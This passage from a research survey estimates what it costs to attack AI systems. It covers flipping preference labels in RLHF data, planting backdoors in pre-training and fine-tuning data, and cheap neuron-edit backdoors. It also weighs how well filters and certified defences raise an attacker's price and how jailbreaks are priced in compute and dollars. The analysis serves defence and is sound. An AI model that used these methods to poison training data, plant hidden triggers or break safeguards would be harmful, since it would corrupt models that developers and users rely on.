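| | Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| | Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

A third dataset had fewer training comparisons than the models had features, and there the method saved nothing, as the theory predicts.

These reductions are modest. On HH-RLHF, the original attack flips about 8,000 labels, and the version with the fewest flips still changes about 5,600. For Phi-3.5-mini, that version also had only half the effect, and the experiment doesn't show whether RLHFPoison would have done just as well with 30% fewer flips. The original attack's 5% flip rate is not the minimum either, since *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels.

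### Where the assumptions matter

The calculation assumes that the attacker sees every label and knows the reward model's features, though a real rater sees only their own share of the records. This assumption is safe for a lower bound, because an attacker who knows less can't succeed by changing fewer labels.

Fixing the target in advance is less safe. The proof finds the fewest label changes that reproduce one particular reward model, but an attacker who wants longer answers, or a model that obeys them, would accept many different reward models. In the toy case, suppose that ten raters had judged each comparison and the attacker only wanted the weight on length to be negative. The attacker would then need to bring the total below 4, which they could do by flipping seven of the ten votes on D. That amounts to changing 0.7 of a label, less than the "minimum" of 1. A lower bound for the attacker's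 actual goal would have to cover every reward model that achieves it.

The fixed features are also a simplification, because developers usually train the whole model, which changes the features. The labels may then no longer determine a single reward model, so the theory counts an attack as successful if training *could* end at the target. In the worst case, all the totals combine into one, as in the toy example, and the minimum number of changed labels can be much lower. The paper calls this case too conservative, since real training may never reach the target. With fixed features, an attacker facing a richer set must change at least as many labels, which is some reason to expect larger reward models to be harder to steer.

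Finally, counting flips assumes that every label costs the same to change. The theory allows any weighted total, so this assumption is easy to relax in part. If a senior reviewer checks comparison D, and changing it costs four times as much as changing any one of A, B or C, the three-flip attack becomes the cheaper one. But no set of weights can reflect how much cheaper it may be to bribe one rater than many.

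### Whole labels and a fixed budget

Finding the fewest labels an attacker must change is easy if labels can be fractional, but NP-hard if they must be whole. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) point out in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that the computation can therefore become unmanageable on large datasets. They study a simplified form of DPO in which each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. Dividing the total shift an attacker needs by the most that one flip can provide gives a lower bound on the number of flips.

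They also prove a sharper condition. Let *G* be the shift the attacker needs, *B* the largest effect of any one flip, and *μ* a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the two most similar flips point in the same direction. No attack with *K* flips can hit its target exactly if

*G*² > *B*²(*K* + *μK*(*K* − 1))

Suppose *G* is ten times *B*. The condition rules out attacks with fewer than 10 flips if some flips reinforce each other perfectly (*μ* = 1), and attacks with fewer than 100 if all flips point in unrelated directions (*μ* = 0). A developer might therefore raise the minimum by collecting more varied comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested their methods on at most 401 real comparisons with ten planted flips, so nobody knows how informative the condition would be at the scale of a real dataset.

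In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, a follow-up on defence, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) remove the *K* comparisons whose flips could do the most harm, and prove a limit on how far any *K* flips can then move the model. The limit has to include the harm done by discarding honest data, which can be serious when data is scarce. In the toy example, removing D weakens the preference for length so much that flipping A alone reverses it, although flipping A would not reverse it with all five comparisons in place.

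### Certified defences

Another approach is to change the training procedure to make a lower bound easy to prove. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Inserting or deleting one example affects only one part, and so at most one vote. If 70 of 100 models choose one answer and 20 choose the runner-up, an attacker has to switch 25 votes to force a tie, so no attack on fewer than 25 examples can change the result. Each prediction has its own such number, called its certificate.

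For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi proved that the prediction would not change even if an attacker flipped more than 600 training labels in MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, or more than 300 in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. If the attacker can insert whole images, the guarantee covers more than 500 insertions for MNIST but only nine for CIFAR-10.

The voting argument assumes that one altered example is enough to control a model's vote, which is often much too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many label flips each model could withstand. With ten models on CIFAR-10, they certified a median of 219 flips, while the voting argument could never certify more than five. Splitting the same data among 1,000 models lowered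 the median to 173. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. The calculation is exact for infinitely wide networks but only approximate for real ones.

All of these certificates count altered examples and ignore how much the attacker alters each one. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of altered examples and the size of each alteration. This better reflects how hard a real attack is, because small edits are probably harder to notice, but the method also covers only classifiers.

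### Certificates for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) gave the first certificates for generated text. Ghitu and Wicker divided HH-RLHF into 20 parts, used DPO to train a model on each, and had the models vote on every token. They did this with three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. With the best voting rule, changing a single comparison could not alter the first token of any test answer, and the guarantee lasted for about eight tokens on average. Against nine changed comparisons, the guarantee covered the first token of 42% to 62% of answers and lasted for about one token.

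Developers may care more about whether an attacker can force a particular harmful reply than about whether the wording changes. For at least 99% of prompts, Ghitu and Wicker certified that changing any three labels could not force the first token of such a reply. For nine changes, they could certify this for 26% to 55% of prompts. However, an attacker would have to use the same nine changes against every prompt, and any such attack would leave at least 92% of a batch safe.

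Even a unanimous vote of 20 models can certify at most nine changes, less than 0.006% of the dataset. The smallest attack described above flipped about 5,600 labels in the same dataset. The gap between proofs and attacks is still large, but these figures aren't lower and upper bounds on the same number, because they concern different goals and the certificate applies only to the voting system, not to a model trained in the usual way. Certifying 5,600 changes by voting would take at least 11,201 models, each trained on about 14 comparisons. The voting system is probably much more secure than its certificate guarantees. When Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the comparisons, the attack's highest success rate was 48.9% on a single model and 5.7% on the voting system.

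Larger certificates are possible when each model needs little training data. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a model that chooses which software tool to call, using 100 examples for each copy, and certified a median of 249 changes among the 50,000 examples. The copies chose the right tool 67% of the time. Running them one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. A developer with enough hardware could run them in parallel.

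Each of these proofs covers one stage of training. The HH-RLHF certificates assume that the attacker changes only the preference data, so they set no lower bound on the cost of poisoning pre-training documents or editing the reward model. Either attack could cost less than changing the preference data.

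## Experiments: the cost of planting a backdoor, and what defences add to it

No one has yet proved a useful lower bound on the cost of poisoning a large model's pre-training data. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers play the attacker. A successful attack gives an upper bound on part of the cost for an attacker with the same access as the researchers.

### How many documents it takes

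The 250-document result comes from 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best performance from a fixed amount of compute, and the rest on half or double that. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions, and trained three models for each combination of settings. They assume an attacker who can add a fixed number of documents, with any content, to the training data but can't change anything else.

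Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text, to detect the gibberish that the trigger should produce. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. No attack succeeded with 100 documents, but the rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250.

The threshold is probably less sharp than that suggests. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) planted a similar backdoor in a 410-million-parameter model. With 50 documents, the success rate was 56% to 79%, depending on the run and on how strictly success was defined. With 250 documents the rate reached 100%, and adding more, up to 5,000, did not improve it. An attacker who only needs the backdoor to work most of the time might need well under 250 documents.

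### Why a fixed count is cheaper than a percentage

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models cost more to poison because they train on more text. The comparison below uses the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Training text | Documents needed at 0.1% | Documents needed at a fixed count |
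|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | about 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | about 155,000 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 6 million | 250, if the pattern holds |

If each document cost $1 to place, the attacker's bill would rise from $7,100 to $155,000 between the first two rows under the percentage rule, but stay at $250 under the fixed count. Under the fixed count, training on more text gives a developer no extra protection. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to pick up any given page. The last row is a guess, because its dataset is almost forty times the size of the largest one in the experiment.

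Souly and colleagues also tested whether the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples or on their percentage of the training data. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned, this time to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Runs with the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the percentage. The attack needed more poisoned examples only when many of them fell into the same batch (the group of examples a model learns from in one step), which is unlikely if the attacker is posting documents on the web.

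Finding the number 250 was expensive. Training one 13-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is very roughly $100,000 of rented computing, and the experiment included nine models of that size. In Yee's terms this is a cost of discovery, which an attacker can avoid by reading the paper.

### What the poison achieved

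A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is of little use except for sabotage. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a more valuable behaviour could be quite different, and Souly and colleagues list this among the open questions.

They did test a more harmful behaviour at the fine-tuning stage, where they taught Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released chat model, to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. An attacker who reaches this stage has an easier job because the backdoor has less later training to survive.

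The main uncertainty about pre-training attacks is whether the backdoor survives later training. When Souly and colleagues continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poison. They didn't put their models through realistic safety training, and they state that they demonstrated no end-to-end attack. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, but Anthropic's researchers had not planted those backdoors during pre-training.

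The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived later training on clean data, but reaching a 92.7% success rate took about 240 times as many poisoned tokens as 250 of the gibberish documents contain. Attacks with far less poison worked only some of the time, so 250 documents is a poor guide to how much poison it takes to produce a harmful agent.

### Fine-tuning attacks

The lowest published cost of planting a backdoor is about 30 cents. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that writes the poisoned examples, checks them and runs the fine-tuning with little human help. One attack on Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 poisoned examples, took about 21 minutes. It used 0.12 hours of GPU time, worth roughly $0.30, and about $0.02 of calls to a commercial model.

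With 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, the model recommended a chosen restaurant chain in 89% of triggered tests. In a second task, it repeated a false claim about the chain in 95%. The attack also worked on models whose weights OpenAI keeps private. Li and colleagues uploaded the poisoned data to the company's fine-tuning service. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 99.85% of the time on GPT-4o. With ten, it succeeded 47% of the time on the smaller GPT-4o mini.

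In all of these tests the attacker ran the fine-tuning. The 30 cents is therefore the price of making a backdoored copy of a model, and is a poor guide to the price of corrupting a model that someone else is training. It also excludes the work of building the system, which an attacker can now skip because the method is public. Some behaviours are also harder to plant. Li and colleagues had to poison half of the training data to make a model write favourable reviews of scientific papers, and the success rate still reached only 56%.

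*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who supplies some of the fine-tuning data but doesn't control the training. Most studies choose their poisoned examples at random from a pool. This one kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and found that the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples it used. In one full-size test, with nine poisoned examples and 900 clean ones, random choices made Llama 3 8B refuse harmless requests 20% of the time on average, while the set chosen by the paper's search did so 80% of the time. Careful choice also helped attackers who flipped preference labels, but the improvement over random choice was much smaller.

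The search needed about 1,500 small runs, each fine-tuning and testing a model, plus about ten full-size runs. If each small run took three minutes, together they would use 75 GPU-hours. At the $2.50 an hour implied by the AutoBackdoor figures, they would cost a little under $190, or about 600 times the cost of a single AutoBackdoor attack.

Further searching soon brings smaller gains. On a much smaller model, where a run took about a minute, 370 runs produced a poisoned set with a 68% success rate. A different method reached 74% but needed about 6,500 runs. Testing random sets and keeping the best one levelled off at around 44%.

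The search also worked on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that Muhamed and colleagues could access only through a fine-tuning service. Two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones gave 72% after 200 runs, compared with an average of 16% for random pairs.

An attacker outside a lab would find this harder, because the search requires fine-tuning a model close to the target. Poison sets chosen for Llama 3 8B beat random sets on six of nine other models for two of the backdoors, and on four of nine for the third. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data without choosing new poison, the attack failed completely under one training method. Under another, closer to ordinary practice, individual runs still had success rates as high as 71%.

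### Poisoned models and datasets in public

Some attackers can avoid a lab's systems by publishing a poisoned model or dataset and waiting for others to use it. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, for under $100. An attacker who did the same would still have to persuade people to run the backdoored model.

In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The attack happens in post-training, the stages after pre-training. The attacker needs no password or employee inside the developer's company, but does need the developer to choose the poisoned dataset or checkpoint over the alternatives.

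*Kerkoporta* (2026) sets out a test of a post-training backdoor on coding models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The first phase of training uses about 15,000 coding tasks, and the second uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The test compares each poisoned model with a clean one on two ordinary coding benchmarks, because a drop in performance would reveal the attack. Few people would adopt a poor coding model, so an attacker who doesn't start from a good one must also pay for the ordinary training that makes it useful.

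An attacker who can edit a model's weights may be able to plant a backdoor without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons turned a capable agent into one with a hidden backdoor. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). The computing bill must therefore be close to zero, and nearly all of the attacker's cost lies in getting access to the weights and avoiding detection. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents could spot the unusual edits, which gives labs a fairly cheap way to raise the attacker's risk of being caught.

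### Making the poison and delivering it

These prices are hard to compare because they cover different parts of an attack. A simple way to separate the parts is to write the attacker's cost as

*C* = *M* + *Nd* / *s*

- *M* is the cost of designing, making and testing the poison.
- *N* is the number of poisoned items that must end up in the training data.
- *d* is the cost of submitting one item, including any risk to the attacker.
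- *s* is the share of submitted items that get through.

AutoBackdoor's 30 cents and Paxton-Fear's $100 count towards *M*. Souly and colleagues estimate *N*, and *Pick Your Poison* shows that an attacker can get more out of the same *N* by spending more on *M*. None of these experiments measures *d* or *s*, because the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves.

The study of web comments described earlier estimated *s* at about 0.13%, which implies some 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into a corpus. Delivery would cost $190 if each attempt cost a tenth of a cent, or $19,000 if each cost ten cents because websites block accounts and the attacker has to keep replacing them. Nobody has published a measured value for *d*, so the total could easily be off by a factor of a hundred.

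In a well-known 2023 estimate, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost $60, or about 0.15 cents for each of 40,000 images. The money would have bought control over images that the dataset already listed, so the estimate covers delivering the poisoned data but not designing a backdoor. It is best treated as a historical figure, because it applies to 2023 prices and to one public dataset whose contents an attacker could look up in advance.

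The same researchers argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues note that this would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pre-training dataset. On that estimate, a single website could supply more than the 0.1% that earlier studies assumed, and far more than 250 documents. But this too was an argument about what an attacker could do, and it didn't account for how much of the text a particular lab's filters would keep.

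For a lab's private fine-tuning data, *s* may be close to 1 if the attacker is a trusted contractor, but *d* includes the risk of losing a job or going to prison. With *d* that high, an attacker has good reason to spend $190 choosing nine examples well instead of submitting ninety chosen at random.

Adding up the lowest figure for each part of an attack doesn't give the cost of the whole attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes this point about attacks on AI agents more generally. Demonstrating each step in a laboratory isn't the same as observing the whole attack, and success rates from one experiment may not carry over to another. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of a dormant backdoor reaching many agents and later causing destruction across all of them. For attacks on training, separate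 experiments have covered making the poison, delivering it and surviving later training, mostly on different models. A staged exercise on a lab's own pipeline could test all three together.

### The exchange rate of a defence

In the cost formula, a filter that removes poisoned documents lowers *s*. Xu and colleagues argue that the useful measure of such a filter is its exchange rate, meaning how many times more an attacker must spend for the same result once the filter is in place. If the filter removes a fraction *p* of the poisoned documents, the attacker can make up for it by submitting

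1 / (1 − *p*)

times as many.

Take an attack that needs 250 documents and a filter that removes 90% of them. If the attacker submits 250, about 25 get through and the attack fails. A study that tested only this would report that the filter cut the success rate from 100% to roughly zero. If the attacker submits 2,500, about 250 get through and the attack works again. The filter's exchange rate is 10, which is worth having but is a long way from complete protection. A filter that removes 99% has an exchange rate of 100 and forces the attacker to submit 25,000. (Because of chance, 2,500 submissions would fall short of 250 survivors about half the time. An attacker who wanted to be 95% sure would submit about 2,760.)

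Xu and colleagues conclude that neither filter is a barrier at the scale of the web, where one more document costs almost nothing. They add that none of the defence papers they surveyed reports an exchange rate. They read 48 of these papers in full, all of which cite a benchmark for backdoors in image classifiers and propose defences against backdoors already in a model. Many of those defences repair the model instead of filtering data, so one would not expect an exchange rate for filtering, which makes its absence a little less damning. Xu and colleagues make the argument briefly and don't measure an exchange rate themselves.

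The exchange rate in documents can also differ a lot from the rate in dollars. Suppose designing the poison costs $10,000 and the attack needs 250 documents.

| Filter removes | Total cost at $1 per submission | Exchange rate in dollars | Total cost at $100 per submission | Exchange rate in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $10,250 | – | $35,000 | – |
| 90% | $12,500 | 1.2 | $260,000 | 7.4 |
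| 99% | $35,000 | 3.4 | $2,510,000 | 72 |

The 90% filter adds only about a fifth to the attacker's total cost when submissions are cheap, because most of the money goes on design, but it multiplies that cost by more than seven when submissions are expensive. A lab's filter therefore deters attackers more if the lab also makes each submission more expensive, for instance by checking who its contributors are.

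Rejected documents can also prompt an investigation, unless the lab deletes them without looking at them. An attacker who submits 2,500 documents to get past the 90% filter will have about 2,250 rejected. If each of those has a one in a thousand chance of making someone investigate, the chance of at least one investigation is about 90%. Xu and colleagues leave out this risk, which seems to me the strongest reason to think that a 90% filter could stop some attackers.

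The formula also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. If the documents all follow a single pattern, the filter may well catch all of them or miss all of them. If it recognises the pattern, sending ten times as many copies won't help, and the attacker has to pay for a new design. If it doesn't, the exchange rate is 1.

Ordinary quality filters already impose an exchange rate, though nobody designed them for security. In the study of web comments, a developer's filters let through 5.5% of the comments that reached them, or about one in 18, which gives an exchange rate of 18. An attacker who learned which kinds of comments the filters tend to pass could probably lower the exchange rate.

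### How weak attacks flatter a defence

A filter's removal rate *p* can depend on how much of the data is poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for training sets of images and text that has to estimate how much of the data to remove. Against one attack, it caught all of the poison when 10% of the examples were poisoned. When the share rose to 20%, it caught only 3.38% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 90.35% of the time. The filter had ranked the examples well but removed far too few. Removing the top-ranked 20% would have cut the success rate to 0.01%. Anyone who had tested the filter only at 10% would have concluded that an attacker could not get poison past it by adding more examples.

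Research on backdoors has mostly poisoned 5% of the training data or less, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). That is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider who has to stay unnoticed. But someone who builds and publishes a malicious model can poison all of the data, so a defence that works well in tests at 5% may not protect the people who download that model.

Poison that is easy to spot can be filtered out, which has the same effect as using too little. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge whether prompts looked suspicious. It flagged nearly 100% of those from older attacks that insert odd words, 40% to 70% of those from attacks meant to be harder to notice, and only 5% to 8% of those their own system wrote. Using this judge as a filter would give a lab an exchange rate of about 1.7 to 3.3 against the second group and less than 1.1 against the third. For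 the third group, the attacker would need to make at most nine extra examples for every hundred that get past the filter, and the whole batch costs about two cents in calls to a commercial model. Current models would probably be better judges than GPT-4, but attackers can use them too.

Li and colleagues' results less clearly support their further claim that their backdoors are harder to remove from a trained model. On the restaurant task, their attack still worked 71% to 90% of the time after four repair methods were tried, compared with 66% to 86% for the older attacks. Only one method did noticeably worse against the new attack than against the older ones. More importantly, none of the methods came close to removing any of the backdoors.

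An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, gives a fairer test. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) tests such an attack on models that learn from chemical structures, where a lab can reject any record that isn't a valid molecule. It reports the share of attempted poison that passes this check, which is the figure needed to calculate an exchange rate. The adaptive attack gets 100% through because it discards invalid candidates before submitting anything, so the exchange rate is 1 when counted in submissions. The true rate is somewhat higher because the attacker must do extra work to find valid candidates, which the study doesn't count.

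*ShieldRAG* (2026) measured how much adapting to a defence helps an attacker in a related setting, a filter for documents that a chatbot looks up while answering questions. Out of five poisoned documents per question, an average of 1.07 survived the first round of filtering, rising to 2.27 when the attacker knew the filter's thresholds and could reword the documents. The exchange rate for that round fell from 4.7 planted documents per survivor to 2.2. But the share of questions with poisoned evidence in the second round rose only from 56% to 65%, probably because the extra documents went mostly to questions that were already affected. An exchange rate should therefore compare the cost of reaching the same final result, and counting surviving documents is only a rough substitute.

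Testing with random poison can mislead a lab in much the same way. If a lab tests a defence with nine randomly chosen examples that would have worked only 20% of the time without it, a low success rate is weak evidence that the defence had any effect. A more informative test uses the strongest set the lab can find within a stated search budget, then measures how much that budget or the set must grow once the defence is in place.

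### What the lab pays

A defence with a high exchange rate may still not be worth using if it damages the model too much. The main experiments in *TARE* measure this damage. Xu and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in whether the data contained enough poison to plant a backdoor, and applied the same defence to both. Against one standard attack, seven of the eight defences lowered the clean model's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. A lab that uses such a defence as a precaution loses this accuracy even if nobody attacks.

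An exploratory test on a language model with about 7 billion parameters compared 17 ways of retraining it to remove a backdoor, and nine worked. The mildest of the nine lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 5.4 points, and a clean model's score by 5.7. The six treatments gentler than that one left the backdoor working between 44% and 96% of the time. This is thin evidence because it comes from only one poisoned model, but it suggests that retraining which does little harm to the lab's model may also add little to the cost of an attack.

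A lab that discovers poison could instead go back to a copy of the model saved before the poison arrived. Xu and colleagues point out that if 250 documents are spread evenly through the training data, the first appears on average after just 0.4% of the training. Going back that far means starting again. By the estimate above, that would cost roughly $100,000 in computing for a 13-billion-parameter model, and vastly more for a leading lab's model. If all the poison came from one known source that the lab had trained on late, it could go back to just before that point and lose much less.

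## Tests on finished models: attacks measured in compute and dollars

Most published figures for the cost of attacking AI models are for jailbreaks. A jailbreak attacks a finished model and leaves its weights unchanged, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of attacking training by poisoning a dataset or bribing a rater. But jailbreak figures are the most developed ones in use, and anyone who tried to estimate the cost of attacks on training would run into many of the same problems.

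### Computing needed to break half the requests

*Risk Under Pressure* counts the arithmetic operations an attack uses. The count covers the target model, any second model that generates prompts for the attacker, and a judge model that classifies each answer as harmful or not. A model with *N* parameters uses about 2*N* operations for each token it processes, so the researchers could estimate the total from the lengths of the texts. They gave each attack up to ten tries at each of 200 harmful requests, then plotted the share of requests on which it had succeeded against the average computation used so far, which they call a risk-compute curve. Their main measure is the computation at which the curve first reaches 50%, in TFLOPs (here, trillions of operations). They record this as infinite for an attack that doesn't reach 50% within ten tries.

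The tests covered versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of its training. Pre-training was followed by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which automatic checks score the answers. The template attack places the request inside ready-made text. The rewriting attack uses a second model to revise the prompt after each failure. The gradient attack uses the target's weights to search for text that weakens its refusals.

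| Stage of training | Template attack (TFLOPs to 50%) | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| SFT | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| DPO | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| RLVR | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the template attack 5.7 times as expensive, but the two later stages halved its cost. Schechter's definition uses the cheapest attack, which is the template attack in every row. A lab that tested only the final model would find it 2.8 times as expensive to attack as the base model, and wouldn't learn that the model was twice as expensive to attack two stages earlier.

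The researchers suggest that preference data contains too few adversarial prompts, and that rewarding correct answers can weaken a model's refusals. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them. The figure for SFT is also sensitive to small changes in the results. The template attack succeeded on almost exactly 50% of the requests after ten tries, so a slightly lower success rate would have made the figure infinite instead of 52.4. The success rates after ten tries don't have this problem, and the order is the same: 50% for SFT, 67% for DPO and 90% for RLVR.

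Comparing attacks on the same scale shows that some improvements protect mainly against attacks that need a lot of compute. Among Qwen2.5 models, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the compute needed for the gradient attack by 20, but for the template attack by only 2.8. Extra safety training had even less effect on another model, Qwen3-4B, where it multiplied the compute needed by 1.2 for the template attack and 1.4 for the rewriting attack. The gradient attack never reached 50% success on the original Qwen3-4B, but reached it on the safety-trained version at 189 TFLOPs. The compute needed to attack the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment among the best protected and cybercrime among the worst.

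### What that computing costs

If a rented GPU costs $2.50 an hour, the rate implied by the AutoBackdoor experiments, and sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the 52.4 TFLOPs for the SFT model would take 0.13 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent per request.

The experiment's running times imply a higher price. A full run of the template attack, with up to ten tries at each of 200 requests, took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour. At $2.50 an hour, that is 0.6 to 1.3 cents per request, roughly a hundred times the price based on operation counts. One likely reason is that generating text one token at a time leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. The operation counts may also be too low. By the formula above, a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads about 2,000 tokens uses 32 TFLOPs, which is more than the total of 9.2 reported for the base model.

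Either way, the computing costs around a cent or less. The 5.7-fold improvement from supervised fine-tuning adds less than about a cent to the attacker's bill. Counting operations is a reasonable way to compare attacks or models under equal effort, but these totals are far too small to deter an attacker.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that compute is the wrong unit for measuring attacks on closed models. Outsiders generally don't know how much compute a closed model uses. Providers also limit attackers in ways that have little to do with compute, by restricting how fast customers can send requests, looking for abuse, and suspending accounts. Two attacks that use the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to these measures. The paper therefore counts calls to the target model and calls to the attacker's own model separately.

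The best attack can depend on how many calls the attacker is allowed. On one small model, He et al. found that using a second model to search for prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for simple random variation. Within 100 calls, random variation led by 96.0% to 91.5%. An attacker who expects to lose the account quickly would therefore choose the search method, while one with unlimited access might prefer random variation.

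A call to a model can cost an attacker much more than the computing behind it. If a provider closes an account after 20 suspicious calls on average, and a replacement account costs $5, each call costs the attacker 25 cents. That is at least 20 times the computing cost of a whole request in the template experiment. A provider could therefore raise the price of a jailbreak more by improving its account checks than by making the model several times harder to break.

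### Attempts, and cost per success

Some researchers estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. This is hard to do from a short test because requests differ a lot in difficulty. A simple calculation treats a request that fails 100 times as one that will never succeed, although it might succeed on the 300th try. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how difficulty varies across the set of requests. Its predictions of the success rate after 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple calculation.

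In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *α* depends on the attack, the target and the judge. If a test of *n* tries per request has a success rate of *S*, the number of tries needed for a success rate of *τ* is about

*N*<sub>τ</sub> = *n* × [(1 − *S*) / (1 − *τ*)]<sup>1/*α*</sup>

Suppose 10% of requests still fail after 200 tries each, and the attacker wants to cut that to 5%. The attacker needs about 400 tries per request if *α* is 1, but 800 if *α* is 0.5. In three real cases, Feng and colleagues found that reaching a 95% success rate took 223, 320 and 484 tries per request. Their predictions from 200 tries were 197, 382 and 466. At a cent per try, even 484 tries would cost less than $5 per request, provided the attacker's account stayed open.

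*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate to get the effort per successful jailbreak. Its defence trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across a conversation before answering. In one test with up to ten attempts per request, the attack on the undefended model took 3.5 attempts on average and succeeded 90.8% of the time. Against the defended model, it took 8.0 attempts and succeeded 38.3% of the time. The average number of attempts per request slightly more than doubles, but the number per success rises by a factor of 5.4, from 3.9 to 20.9, because more requests fail and the attempts spent on them also count.

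This ratio is the kind of exchange rate that Xu and colleagues wanted for data filters. Miah and colleagues report rates from 3.1 to 122 across seven attacks that spread a request over several turns. The 122 is very uncertain because it depends on an attack that succeeded on only two of 120 requests (1.7%). Two more successes would have cut the rate to about 61. None of the attacks was adaptive. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew which signs the model detects could write prompts that avoid them, so the rates against an informed attacker are probably lower.

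*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a single score that discounts each success for the extra queries it took, with a penalty that grows with the square of the number of steps. The score ranks attacks by speed as well as success, but it has no unit, so it can't be compared with what an attacker might gain.

### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

The most detailed attempt to price attacks in dollars is *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested the leading models of four companies with the same set of attacks. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

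The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of these domains. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped those that failed on more than half. They tried the rest on 24 more requests, and ran the full set of 72 only on those that passed again.

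The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies that the searches cost roughly $3,700 and $5,000.

This kind of average suits a tester who wants as many jailbreaks as possible, but an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also model someone who tries the combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one. Their estimate is the product of four quantities.

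- The price of one attempt, from the length of the texts and the provider's charges.
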